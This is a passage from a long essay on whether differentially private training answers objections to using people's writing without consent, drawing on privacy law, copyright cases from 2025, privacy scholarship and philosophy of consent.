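This is where DP matters most in European law. Its defenders can say that regulators have accepted their central idea, that a model with almost no trace of you is no longer your concern. But the same regulators say that the developer still broke the law, so your small influence on the model limits the legal consequences without making the training lawful. Regulators can punish the developer for the training itself, and the opinion leaves room for corrective orders even when the model is anonymous.

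American regulators have sometimes been stricter. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC said the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had combined millions of faces from those photos with public datasets to develop its own face recognition technology. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric data. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, described this as making the company forfeit the fruits of its deception.

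In 2022, the FTC accused WW, formerly Weight Watchers, of using a weight-loss app to collect data from children as young as eight without the parental consent that US law requires. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

These orders don't depend on how much the data influenced the models. If Everalbum had trained with an ε of 0.1 for each user, it would still have developed its models partly from users' photos, and would still have had to delete the models. The orders are meant to stop a company profiting from data it shouldn't have had, and a model can be valuable even if no single person's data changed it much.

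The orders are weaker as precedents than they may seem. The companies agreed to them, so no judge had to decide whether the remedy was fair. The same remedy would also be far more drastic for a leading chatbot than for a photo app, particularly if only a few of the billions of documents used to train the chatbot were improper. The United States has no general law that requires consent to training. Everalbum had broken its own promises and WW had broken a children's privacy law, while a developer who scrapes the blogger's posts may have promised her nothing.

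### Near access-freeness

Copyright gives the blogger another ground for complaint, since she normally owns the copyright in her posts. It protects how she expresses facts and ideas, but not the facts and ideas themselves, and it applies whether or not the text is personal.

In the United States, someone who claims that a work infringes her copyright generally has to show that its maker had access to hers and produced something substantially similar. Two people who independently write the same sentence haven't copied each other. Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak built a mathematical definition on this idea in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). They compare a model with a "safe" one that never had access to the work in question. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work C, every prompt x and every output y,

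p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

This is the strictest version they consider. It resembles DP, with the safe model in place of the opt-out scenario. But it limits the model's answers rather than its parameters, and only in one direction. The model can be much less likely than the safe model to produce a given text, but not much more likely.

A developer can achieve this without adding noise. It splits the training data in two, so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and trains a model on each. Call the models q₁ and q₂. To answer a prompt, it combines them:

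p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the blogger's post is in the first half, and q₁ recites it 60% of the time in response to some prompt. The second model has never seen it and would produce it by luck with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. The minimum is 10⁻⁴⁰. If Z is 0.4, the combined model recites the post with a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁰, and k is only about 1.3.

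The method fails if another site has republished the post and the copy ends up in the second half, because both models may then reproduce it. The guarantee also protects long passages better than short ones. With k = 20, an output can be about a million times more likely than under the safe model, which is harmless for a page of prose but could expose a phone number.

In *Can Copyright Be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023), Niva Elkin-Koren, Uri Hacohen, Roi Livni and Shay Moran object to treating copyright as a privacy problem. Privacy techniques try to stop an output from depending on any particular input. Copyright law, they argue, exists partly to encourage people to use each other's works, and forbids only unlicensed use of protected expression. A model may take facts, ideas and a general style from a single book, or quote a line of it in a review, without infringing copyright. The law deliberately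 gives authors no veto over much of what others learn from their work. If judges treated every detectable influence as infringement, copyright would become much stricter.

Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) criticizes the definition as too weak, proving that a near access-free model can still enable word-for-word copying. In an artificial example, a model answers the prompt "1" with the first binary digit of a computer file containing a novel, "2" with the second digit, and so on. A safe model would guess each digit correctly half the time, so this model is only twice as likely to give the right digit, and k is 1. But a user who sends a few million prompts gets the entire novel. DP doesn't have this weakness, because it limits what the whole model reveals, however many prompts people send.

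Cohen proposed a replacement called clean-room copy protection. It compares the real model with a "clean room", where the user behaves the same way but the model has never learned from the work. If the user would probably not have copied anything in the clean room, they should be unlikely to copy by accident with the real model. Someone who pastes in a chapter and asks for it back gets no such protection. Cohen proved that DP provides this protection if, roughly, no copyrighted work's expression appears in more than one item of the training data.

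This is the best case for DP as an answer to a copyright complaint, but the condition is hard to meet because popular song lyrics appear on hundreds of websites, and novels turn up in reviews, fan pages and pirated copies. Cohen's definition, like near access-freeness, also concerns the model's output, but the developer had to copy the works to train the model.

### What the courts have decided

Judges have had to consider both kinds of copying. These are five decisions from 2025:

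| Case | Country | What the judges decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v Ross* (February) | US | Copying legal summaries to build a rival search tool was not fair use |
| *Bartz v Anthropic* (June) | US | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
| *Kadrey v Meta* (June) | US | Training was fair use on the evidence these authors had offered |
| *Getty Images v Stability AI* (November) | England | An image model that stores no copies of photographs is not itself an infringing copy |
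| *GEMA v OpenAI* (November) | Germany | Song lyrics memorized in a model are unlawful copies |

All five are first-instance decisions, which higher courts can overturn. "Fair use" is the American rule that allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

The ruling in *GEMA v OpenAI* depended on memorization. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The Munich court concluded that the model itself contained the lyrics and that storing them there was a form of copying. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, but the court held that it doesn't cover a model that keeps the works. The court also held OpenAI, rather than its users,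 responsible for the outputs.

GEMA would have had a much weaker complaint against a model that had memorized nothing, so DP could in principle have helped OpenAI. But famous lyrics appear too often in training data for a guarantee like VaultGemma's to cover them. The Goldfish method that the Apertus team used, or filtering the lyrics out before training, might have helped more.

The English court's decision supports the same conclusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that the Stable Diffusion model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the country. The judge disagreed because the model didn't store the photographs, though she later gave Getty permission to appeal. On this reasoning, a developer who can prove how little a model retains has a good defence against the claim that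 the model is a copy, but not against a claim about copies made during training.

Those earlier copies cost Anthropic money. It had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and had also bought printed books and scanned them. Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had memorized the plaintiffs' books, and still found the training to be fair use, since the plaintiffs didn't claim that any infringing text had reached users. He also ruled that Anthropic could lawfully scan the books it had bought, but not keep the pirated ones in a permanent library. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to delete its models.

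No value of ε would have changed that result, because ε limits how much a book can contribute to a model and has no bearing on where the developer got the book. The ruling only partly supports the consent objection. In Alsup's view, the authors could object to the piracy, but a developer who buys a copy of a novel can train on it even if the novelist says no.

In *Kadrey v Meta*, the plaintiffs couldn't get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of their books, which fits the finding by Cooper and colleagues that it had memorized hardly any of *Sandman Slim*. But Judge Vince Chhabria thought there was a better argument, that a model trained on many books can flood the market with competing ones and so reduce human authors' sales, even if it never copies a sentence. He expected this argument to succeed in many cases, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered almost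 no evidence for it. Alsup had rejected a similar argument two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

If Chhabria is right, copyright law recognizes something close to the collective objection. Differential privacy could guarantee that no single thriller had much influence on a model, but new thrillers generated with the model would still flood the market.

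*Thomson Reuters v Ross* is the American case closest to a plain refusal of consent. Thomson Reuters refused to license material from Westlaw, its legal research service, to the start-up Ross because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought training material that another company had prepared from Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. Ross's search tool never showed users those summaries, so memorized output was not at issue. Ross still lost, mainly because it had used the material to build a substitute for Westlaw. That reasoning depends on competition, so it would be of little help to a blogger who loses no readers.

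EU copyright law may protect the blogger better. A 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right, which for online material must be done in a machine-readable form. A robots.txt file isn't binding in itself, but it can serve as this reservation, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to follow it. The exception wouldn't cover a developer who copied her posts despite her reservation, however little the model learned from her. A separate exception for scientific research has no opt-out. In 2024, the German photographer Robert Kneschke lost a case over a picture in the LAION image collection, which many developers have used to train models, because a Hamburg court classed the collecting as research. If a similar research collection included the blogger's posts, her robots.txt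 file might not count.

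## What privacy scholars say the definition leaves out

Anthropic's trouble over pirated books came from how it obtained its data, which differential privacy doesn't cover. Some privacy scholars see this as a general weakness of differential privacy. They worry that the technique draws attention away from the people who collect the data.

### Who counts as the threat

Rogaway (2015), in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, raised three objections to DP. The first is that DP treats the owner of a database as the good party and the people who query it as the threat. To Rogaway, the history of data breaches suggested that the main danger comes from the owner and from anyone else who gets all the data at once, such as a thief or a secret government programme. The second is that DP describes harm as something that happens to individuals, although a loss of privacy can harm whole communities.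 The third is that DP presupposes that collecting the data serves some public good, which is often doubtful.

The complaint about the owner closely fits the blogger with the robots.txt file. She objects to the developer, and ε doesn't limit what the developer does with its own copy of her posts.

When Rogaway asked Ilya Mironov, an expert on DP, for a reaction, Mironov answered that the roles in the definition need not match the obvious business relationships. For example, an organization can treat its own analysts as adversaries and let them see sensitive data only through an interface that gives differentially private answers. There are also local versions of DP, which need no trusted owner.

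In local DP, the arrangement that Apple uses, each person's own device adds noise before any data leaves it. Let R be the procedure that the device follows. R is locally private if, for any two answers x and x′ that the person might have, and any report y,

P[R(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · P[R(x′) = y].

This is the ordinary definition for a dataset of one person. Randomized response satisfies it with ε = ln 3.

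Local DP is much less accurate than having a trusted curator add the noise. If 10,000 people answer the survey about disreputable behaviour by randomized response, the researcher's estimate of how many have done it will typically be off by about 87. A curator who collected the true answers and added noise only to the total could offer the same ε with an error of about one. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) proved in *What Can We Learn Privately?* that local algorithms can learn only what an analyst could work out from approximate averages over the data. In practice, this means they cannot learn some patterns that a trusted curator could learn privately, such as a disease striking only people who carry an odd number of the genes on some long, unknown list.

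*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024) describes a compromise called the shuffle model. Each device adds noise to its own data, and a secure intermediary then shuffles everyone's reports. The shuffling adds protection, so each device can add less noise.

Local DP suits counts and short answers better than prose. With a small ε, the blogger's phone would have to be almost equally likely to send any given report, whatever she had written, so the report could not contain her post. A developer could learn a little about people's writing this way, as Apple does with its artificial emails, but it couldn't collect the text itself. The blogger could hardly accuse such a developer of taking her posts, but she could still object that it had used her phone and her writing to produce a report without asking her.

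Rogaway accepted that the definition doesn't specify where the data has to be, but pointed out that any real system must put it somewhere. He argued that efficiency, familiarity, cost and the authorities' "fundamental desire to have and to hold the data" would nearly always favour a central store.

Eleven years later, this prediction looks right for language models but too broad as a general claim. Apple runs a local system on a very large scale, but Google trained VaultGemma on raw text that it held itself. The difference between an error of 87 and an error of one helps explain why developers prefer to hold the raw data. Mironov's suggestion about analysts would protect people from a curious employee, but the same organization would still hold the archive.

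Neither of Mironov's replies addresses harm to communities or the public good. Kasy's externality argument is a more precise version of the objection about communities. Rogaway complained that hardly anyone mentions the alternative of collecting less data, or none.

But collecting less data isn't always better for the people concerned. In *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair*, Dwork and Mulligan (2013) describe a shop that offers discounts to customers who buy free weights and men's shirts. The shop would routinely favour men, but it would need data about its customers' sex to notice. Dwork and Mulligan also point out that permission doesn't affect whether a classification puts people at a disadvantage. The shop's discounts would be just as unfair if every customer had agreed to the tracking.

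Rogaway's final test was whether DP prevents more harm than it does by giving companies "another means of whitewash". He measures neither harm in the essay, but a sentence by one of DP's inventors shows why someone might worry. In the abstract of a 2011 tutorial, Dwork wrote that DP databases, at their best, can make confidential data widely available without institutional review boards or data usage agreements. A similar sentence in her book with Roth leaves out the review boards. Her point was that analysts could safely get access without negotiating each time. But review boards often check that participants consented, and a usage agreement can restrict patients' records to one purpose, such as research on Covid.

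### The hospital and the insurer

*Between Privacy and Utility* (Seeman and Susser, 2024) develops its criticisms through the example of an imaginary hospital. Researchers there want to study a new genetic disease in a small group of patients, and a health data company analyses the records with differential privacy. The patients consent after hearing that the system will not reveal sensitive information about their disease status. A few months later, a life insurer combines the published results with data on people's spending, works out who probably has the disease, and raises their premiums.

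The patients protest that they were promised their status would stay private, and that they would have refused if they had understood the risk. The company replies that the system worked as intended and that the insurer would have drawn similar conclusions without the published results. It adds that the insurer acted on a prediction, so people without the disease may be paying more too.

The company may be right about the system. As in the example of Mary the smoker, DP doesn't cover harm from what a study finds. But the patients had heard something much closer to Dalenius's impossible standard, so they consented on the basis of a promise that nobody could keep. DP also can't establish the company's claim about the insurer, because the guarantee covers the effect of one patient refusing, not of all of them refusing.

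In the same example, a national clinical trial fails to reproduce the researchers' findings. The obvious remedy is to add less noise. Suppose the study had 40 patients, 20 with a certain gene variant and 20 without, and that 14 of those with the variant had severe symptoms, compared with 8 of those without. With ε = 0.1, the noise typically shifts each count by about 10, which hides the difference of 6. With ε = 1, it shifts each count by about 1, so the researchers can see the pattern and have a clear reason to ask for that value.

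Researchers can calculate how much accuracy they lose at each value of ε, but Seeman and Susser think patients have no equally clear way to push back. What a given ε means for a patient depends on her circumstances, which ε leaves out. For example, a hospital could use the same ε to publish how many people in a room or in a whole country have a disease. The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which a snoop already knows about everybody else. That may be true in the room, but no snoop knows that much about a country. According to Seeman and Susser, the US Census Bureau set its privacy loss by deciding how accurate the tables had to be and then finding the smallest ε that would achieve that accuracy.

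A defender can reply that a worst-case limit is valuable because it covers the most exposed patient as well as the typical one. An organization could also set a ceiling on ε before discussing accuracy, perhaps 1, the top of the range that Nissim and colleagues recommend. But such a ceiling may be hard to keep, since even the Census Bureau, which has a legal duty of confidentiality, ended up with an ε of 17.14.

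They also object that DP directs attention to future disclosures. The analysis normally begins with data that somebody already holds, so it doesn't cover whether the hospital should have collected the records or shared them with the company. It also leaves out earlier publications. If the researchers had already published papers on who tends to get the disease, the insurer could use those too, but the privacy accounting would still start from zero.

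Similarly, Google had released Gemma 2 before VaultGemma and trained it on the same mixture of data without DP. VaultGemma's ε of 2 is accurate for VaultGemma, but it doesn't protect someone whose phone number Gemma 2 can output. Local DP wouldn't entirely solve this problem of responsibility, because a company that uses it usually still decides what to measure and how much noise to add.

Seeman and Susser also argue that DP makes informed consent harder. American privacy regulation relies heavily on companies explaining how they will use people's data and on people deciding whether to accept. The legal scholar Daniel Solove pointed out that a short explanation leaves out things people need to know, while a full one overwhelms them. With DP, a full explanation must also cover ε and how it was chosen. The organization has usually fixed ε before it asks anyone, so a patient can only accept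 that value or refuse to join. If a few patients knew how insurers use such studies and refused, the harm would fall on those who knew less. And when something goes wrong, the company can say that it disclosed the risks.

Better explanations would help. In the 2023 experiment that expressed ε as odds, people understood it well enough that it affected their decisions. But those odds describe only the extra risk from one person's participation. The hospital's patients lost money because of what the study found, so an honest explanation would have to cover that risk too.

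Seeman and Susser call DP "a major advance" and say they want to help it succeed. They recommend that organizations show people in concrete terms what an attacker could still learn, as the Census Bureau did when it attacked its own statistics. They also want the people whose data is used to help experts set upper limits on ε. That would give the hospital's patients some power to resist the researchers' request for less noise. The blogger would get a say in how much a model could reveal about her posts, but not in whether the developer used them at all, which is what she wanted.

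Supporters of DP have taken up the call for accountability. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) describes a prototype public registry containing 21 real uses of DP. An entry can list the values of ε and δ, the privacy unit and, at the most detailed level, whom people have to trust and why. Outsiders could then spot an unusually weak guarantee. The 16 practitioners who tried the registry were enthusiastic, but saw obstacles in the effort and risk of publishing such choices. The standard entry has no field for whether the people in the data agreed to its use, or for what entitles the organization to hold it.

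### What defenders claim for DP

Few of DP's defenders say it settles these questions. Dwork and Roth describe it as a definition "tailored to the problem of privacy-preserving data analysis". A central difficulty is that an organization can't know what else an attacker knows. Netflix once published "anonymized" viewing records for a competition, and researchers identified some subscribers by matching the records with the Internet Movie Database. If Netflix had released only differentially private results, the movie database would have helped an attacker learn hardly more about a subscriber in the data than about one who wasn't. The same would be true of any other source that turned up later, and a consent form offers no such protection.

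*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) defends differential privacy in the debate over guessing people's race from census statistics. Another group had guessed the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. Their predictions were about as accurate with differentially private statistics as with the 2010 census, and they concluded that differential privacy might not protect everyone's privacy.

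Bun and the nine other signatories, who include three of DP's four inventors, replied that this was how DP should work. They wrote that to call such an inference a violation would be "to define science to be a privacy attack". They also said the Bureau's 2010 method had been roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses, so replacing it had a large benefit.

Their argument is a good reason not to call every inference a breach of privacy, but it doesn't help someone harmed by an inference. Seeman and Susser mention a man whose credit American Express reduced because his shopping resembled that of people who hadn't paid their bills. DP would not have prevented this. Dwork and Mulligan describe debates over big data as "about values first, and about math and machines only second", and they accept that harms from classification need other remedies, such as tests for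 bias.

*An exercise in careful misreading* (2014), a blog post answering other critics, is similarly modest. It suggests that few people believe DP is a panacea, but that it gives researchers something they can measure and build on. This is a strong defence against the charge that DP leaves things out, but it is of little use against the blogger's objection about consent. Someone who says DP was only meant to limit disclosure can't also say that a small ε is reason enough not to ask her permission. Justifying that would take a theory of when it is acceptable to obtain and use information.

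### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004, defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from. A norm has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the kind of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition for passing it on. In an example from Benthall and Cummings, a family doctor may send a patient's medical record to a specialist when the patient requests a referral. Sending the same record to the patient's employer would usually violate the norm. It would also be a violation if patients could not tell their doctors about their health, because medicine depends on that flow.

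The theory weakens the demand for consent. Benthall and Cummings note that its supporters still doubt that individual control can resolve concerns about data. Consent is only one possible transmission principle, and a warrant or a legal requirement can take its place. A census can therefore be appropriate even though nobody is allowed to refuse. By the same reasoning, a patient's consent doesn't make every use of her records appropriate.

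Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that privacy protections rely too heavily on consent and anonymity, because once a company has obtained consent or made its data anonymous, almost anything it does becomes permissible. They describe a "tyranny of the minority", in which a few people's willingness to share determines what companies can infer about everyone else. Target, for instance, learned the signs of pregnancy from the few customers who had used its baby shower registry.

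Some privacy scholars who criticize anonymity had weaker forms in mind than differential privacy (DP), but their point that companies can act on patterns without knowing anyone's name applies to DP as well. They prefer the approach in medical research, where a review board decides whether a study is worth its risks before any patient sees a consent form. DP could be one of the safeguards such a board considers.

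Yet the theory also gives the blogger an argument that doesn't depend on harm. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), a recent restatement, classifies information by specific kinds, such as symptoms and diagnoses, instead of just as public or private. So her posts being public doesn't make every use of them appropriate. She wrote them for readers, who may link to them or quote them, and she used the web's customary way of telling scrapers to stay away. A developer who copies them anyway has introduced a new recipient and ignored her condition. That looks like a breach, but it's open to dispute, because the custom developed when most scrapers served search engines, and norms can change.

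The value of ε has almost no bearing on that judgement, because training with DP restricts only the flow of information about the blogger's posts from the model to its users. The developer still gets a complete copy of everything she posted on her site.

### Putting ε into the norm

Benthall and Cummings think DP and contextual integrity each supply something the other lacks. DP gives no guidance on which ε suits a hospital or a census. Contextual integrity, in its original form, deals with one person's information passing from sender to recipient, so it is hard to apply to a model trained on many patients' records, where it isn't clear who the subject is or what the model conveys about them.

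They therefore add a sixth part to the norm, a transmission property, which describes what an algorithm does to the information on the way. "With consent" and "as mandated by law" are transmission principles, while "local DP with ε = 1/2" is a transmission property. Here is how the two apply to some of the flows discussed so far:

| Flow | Transmission principle | Transmission property |
|---|---|---|
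| Census tables to the public | The law requires answers and forbids identifying anyone | DP with ε = 17.14 for the data on people |
| Emoji statistics to Apple | The user agreed to share analytics | Local DP with ε = 4 for each daily report |
| The blogger's posts to a developer | None that she accepted | None, since the developer gets a complete copy |

On this analysis, consent and ε answer different questions. A flow can have an excellent transmission property and still violate the transmission principle.

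Benthall and Cummings apply their framework to the census tables that states use to redraw electoral districts. The tables must be accurate enough for redistricting without identifying anyone. In the original theory, DP and the older method of swapping households' details look the same, because both send the same kind of information to the same people under the same law. The sixth part of the framework lets us compare the two methods. It also rules out extreme values of ε, though Benthall and Cummings don't say which value in between is right.

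Their framework offers DP's defenders a better argument than the opt-out comparison. Defenders could propose a norm that lets researchers train models on patients' records without asking each patient, as long as a review board approves the purpose and ε stays below 0.1 per patient. If patients and doctors accepted that norm, a small ε would help make the training appropriate. But defenders would first have to show that patients and doctors do accept it. Benthall and Cummings acknowledge that expectations about DP have not settled, partly because many people don't understand how it works. For scraped writing, the opposition that Loakman and Lin found suggests that no such norm exists. The theory also wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks people are entitled to decide for themselves, whatever the norms are.

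*PIMENTO* (2026) describes software that applies a version of this combination to queries on collections of text. The software translates written norms into rules about what each user may see, and adjusts the noise to protect only the remaining information. If a clinic's norms already allow a nurse to see appointment dates, the software doesn't need to hide them from her, so the answers she gets can be more accurate. The protection therefore depends on who writes the norms. If a developer wrote a norm giving itself access to any public web page, software of this kind would add no noise to hide the blogger's posts from the developer, even if her robots.txt file disallowed crawling.

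## Whether consent protects only against harm

A developer can't give itself permission to use the blogger's posts, but it might argue that it doesn't need permission. The argument goes like this:

1. A developer needs a person's consent only if its use of her data may set back her interests.
2. If the developer trains with DP, the use barely affects her.
3. So the developer doesn't need her consent.

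The conclusion doesn't follow, because a use that barely affects her may still harm her slightly. A defender of DP can repair the argument by adding that trivial risks don't require consent, which is reasonable. Everyone who drives past your house slightly raises your chance of being run over, and nobody thinks drivers need your consent.

The claim that the use barely affects the blogger's interests also holds only if ε is small and covers everything she wrote, the developer keeps its scraped archive secure, and "affects" means the difference her own data makes, as in the opt-out comparison. Even then, if she has an interest in deciding who uses her posts, training on them against her wishes sets back that interest whatever ε is. The argument therefore works only if consent exists to protect her other interests, such as her money, safety and reputation. Medical ethicists have long disputed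 whether it does.

### Harm or autonomy

Consent has been central to research ethics since the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners. Macnish (2020) notes in *Informed Consent* that consent was the first and longest of the Code's principles. That history doesn't settle whether consent protects only against harm, because the prisoners were horribly injured and also never agreed to take part.

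Véliz summarizes how Macnish applies the dispute over why consent matters to personal data. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote a standard textbook of medical ethics, hold that consent matters because it respects autonomy, people's ability and right to live by their own values. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill hold that it matters because it limits harm. On the first view, organizations should ask for consent to every use of personal data, while on the second they may not need to ask when there is no risk of harm, or perhaps only a small one. DP makes this risk small, so using it to answer the consent objection depends on Manson and O'Neill's view.

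Macnish sides with autonomy, while admitting that asking for consent can prevent data collection that would have been good for individuals and society. The best support for this choice comes from medicine, where competent adults can refuse treatment that would almost certainly help them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* presents the puzzle of why doctors should need consent when requiring it is bad for the patient's health. If consent only protected patients from harm, a doctor could skip it whenever the treatment was safe and refusing was dangerous. A defender of the harm account can answer that patients usually know their own interests better than doctors do. But most people think a refusal is binding even when the doctor is right about the patient's interests.

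The harm account is also less useful to DP's defender than it appears. Manson and O'Neill (2012), in *Informational privacy and data protection*, describe consent as a kind of communication by which people waive ethical and legal requirements. A patient who agrees to surgery, for example, waives the rule against cutting people open. On this view, a developer needs the blogger's consent only if some requirement would otherwise forbid what it plans to do. But such requirements needn't all be about harm. If NHS England promised to use GP records only for Covid research, the promise would bind it even if breaking it hurt nobody.

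The autonomy account has the opposite problem of seeming to demand too much. In a talk on data protection law, O'Neill (2011) doubted that a database can be convincingly distinguished from an address book, now that people keep detailed, linkable lists of their contacts. People don't ask for consent before saving a friend's number. Véliz adds that one person's data often describes other people too, as genetic data describes relatives, so nobody can have complete authority over all the information about them. Someone who defends consent on grounds of autonomy therefore has to explain which decisions belong to whom. The blogger's claim depends on whether training on her posts is her decision.

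The consent objection doesn't depend on whether the blogger has lost any privacy. Macnish thinks privacy depends on who has access to your information, not who controls it. If you lose your diary and nobody reads it, you have lost control of it but not your privacy. The blogger could accept this, and accept that a differentially private model reveals nothing about her, and still say the developer should have asked her.

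Even if consent protects only against harm, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Macnish points out that people differ greatly in the risks they are willing to take, and that the companies making decisions about data usually have little to lose if something goes wrong. He recommends that everyone affected take part in the decision. A developer that chooses ε by itself and then declares the risk trivial has a conflict of interest, because it benefits from using the data.

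### Wrongs that leave no trace

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein has a well-known example of a wrong without harm. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home, naps in your bed and leaves without taking or damaging anything. You never find out, but most people think he has wronged you. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein argues that Mill's principle fails to account for wrongs like the stranger's, and he replaces it with a "sovereignty principle", under which each person has a sphere of action where they answer only to themselves.

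Ripstein's *Authority and Coercion* develops the reasoning from Kant. Being free means being independent of other people's choices. A slave whose kind master allows almost everything is still unfree, because every choice depends on the master's permission. Ripstein argues that you are also unfree if other people may use what belongs to you without asking. Someone who rummages through your home for purposes you don't share has taken over your decision about what your things are for, whether or not you are worse off afterwards.

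Judges have reasoned in a similar way about land. *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a collection of legal materials, includes the North Carolina case of *Dougherty v Stepp* (1835). The defendant went onto another man's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge told the jury that this wasn't trespass. The higher court held that every unauthorized entry is a trespass, although the damages may depend on the injury done.

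The case is a fairly close parallel to scraping because the surveyor took away information and left the land as it was. By the court's reasoning, a small ε might reduce what the developer owes the blogger, but it wouldn't excuse the developer for ignoring her file. The parallel is imperfect because the defendant also claimed the land as his own, which gave the owner good reason to worry.

The law of trespass does not excuse an entry just because it is useful. The legal scholar Wendy Gordon notes that there are defences such as necessity, which allows a sailor to dock at a stranger's island to survive a sudden storm. But people who cross a boundary for other socially desirable purposes often have no such defence.

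Someone who thinks consent protects only against harm can still explain why the nap requires it. If strangers could sleep in any bed they were careful with, nobody would feel safe at home, and some of the strangers would be less careful than they thought. A rule against harmless entry therefore prevents harm overall. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help DP's defender. On this view, the need for consent depends on what would happen if people generally used each other's things without asking, which the ε for one blogger can't measure.

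The nap may also be a poor comparison for training on a public blog. Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 people's diaries from their bedrooms while they are at work. A machine counts how many mention the owner's mother, without anyone reading a word. The researcher adds noise to the total, publishes it and puts the diaries back. Another researcher walks past 1,000 houses, counts the red front doors and publishes the total with the same amount of noise. If the noise typically shifts each total by about 10, ε is 0.1 in both studies.

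The first researcher plainly needed permission and the second didn't, because people are entitled to keep their diaries private, while anyone may look at a door from the street. ε can't explain the difference, since it is the same in both cases. So to argue that the blogger's consent was unnecessary, a defender of DP has to show that her posts are more like the doors than the diaries. She published them for anyone to read, which supports the comparison with doors, but she also used robots.txt to ask scrapers to stay away, which counts against it.

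### What she would have said

Perhaps the blogger would have agreed if she had understood how little she had to lose. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, examines when such hypothetical consent counts. It seems to count in an emergency room, where a doctor may give blood to an unconscious patient because the patient would surely have said yes.

There are two familiar objections to relying on hypothetical consent. One is that consent is a power, and a power that nobody uses has no effect. Enoch compares it to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions. The other is that the imagined agreement does no work. Applied to the blogger, the reasoning goes:

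1. The developer may use her posts because she would have agreed.
2. She would have agreed because the risk to her is tiny.
3. So the developer may use her posts because the risk to her is tiny.

The argument no longer involves an agreement, so the defender is left with only the claim that a tiny risk makes consent unnecessary, which is what they were trying to prove.

Enoch thinks hypothetical consent does sometimes matter, and distinguishes two parts of autonomy to explain when. One is non-alienation, which means living in line with your deepest commitments. A doctor has a reason not to give blood to an unconscious Christian Scientist whose faith would have led her to refuse it. What she would have said matters here because the transfusion would go against something central to her life.

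The other part is sovereignty, or having the last say. Enoch imagines a daughter who, worried about her father's health, won't pass him the salt at dinner. Salting his food involves none of his deepest commitments, but it is his decision. If he has asked for the salt, it doesn't matter that he might have decided differently under other conditions. Enoch concludes that when sovereignty is at stake, hypothetical consent "really is no consent at all."

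The blogger has actually refused. If the decision is hers, the developer can't override it by describing a better-informed blogger who would have agreed.

Most people whose writing is in training data never set up a robots.txt file or heard about the scraping, and hypothetical consent is more relevant to them. Some would have agreed. Others object to AI as seriously as the Christian Scientist objects to transfusions, and a developer usually can't tell who they are. Given the opposition Loakman and Lin found, it would be rash to assume that nearly everyone would have agreed. Even people who would have agreed may mind not being asked. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book but would resent your borrowing it without asking.

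A bolder defender could say that a refusal doesn't count if the person ought to have agreed. Suppose a patient's record would help a cancer study and put her at almost no risk. DP strengthens the case that she ought to agree, because it removes one of her best reasons for refusing. But people are usually free to refuse things they ought to agree to. If I ought to lend you my umbrella and don't, you still can't take it. It would also be much harder to show that the blogger has a duty to help a company build a chatbot.

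### Whether learning is a use of anyone

A defender of DP can also deny that training uses the blogger. If a model learns from millions of pages that English adjectives usually come before nouns, it seems odd to say that training used her. Nobody owns that pattern, and the model would have learned it without her. A small ε makes the second point precise by limiting how much anything in the model can depend on her posts.

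This describes the finished model well, but the developer also copied her posts and calculated gradients from them. Someone can use a thing without leaving any sign of it in the result. A builder who borrows a neighbour's ladder without asking has used it, even though the house looks the same as if he had hired one. The diary researcher likewise used the diaries, even though the published total didn't belong to anyone.

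Another reply, which is harder to answer, is that people learn from one another all the time without asking. A novelist may read hundreds of novels before writing one, and owes the writers no more than the price of their books. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) argues for a "freedom to learn", under which anyone with lawful access to information may read, analyse and build on it. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, but the argument has other supporters. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) raises concerns about AI's effects on artists, yet it also rejects the idea that copying without permission is wrong in itself. It warns that relying on copyright would mostly serve a few powerful stakeholders and hurt the more vulnerable people who hope it will protect them.

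If the blogger can't stop a rival from learning from her posts, she needs to explain why she should be able to stop a company from training on them. Differential privacy makes this harder to explain, because a daily reader may pick up far more of her style than a differentially private model would.

### Consent that nobody can properly give
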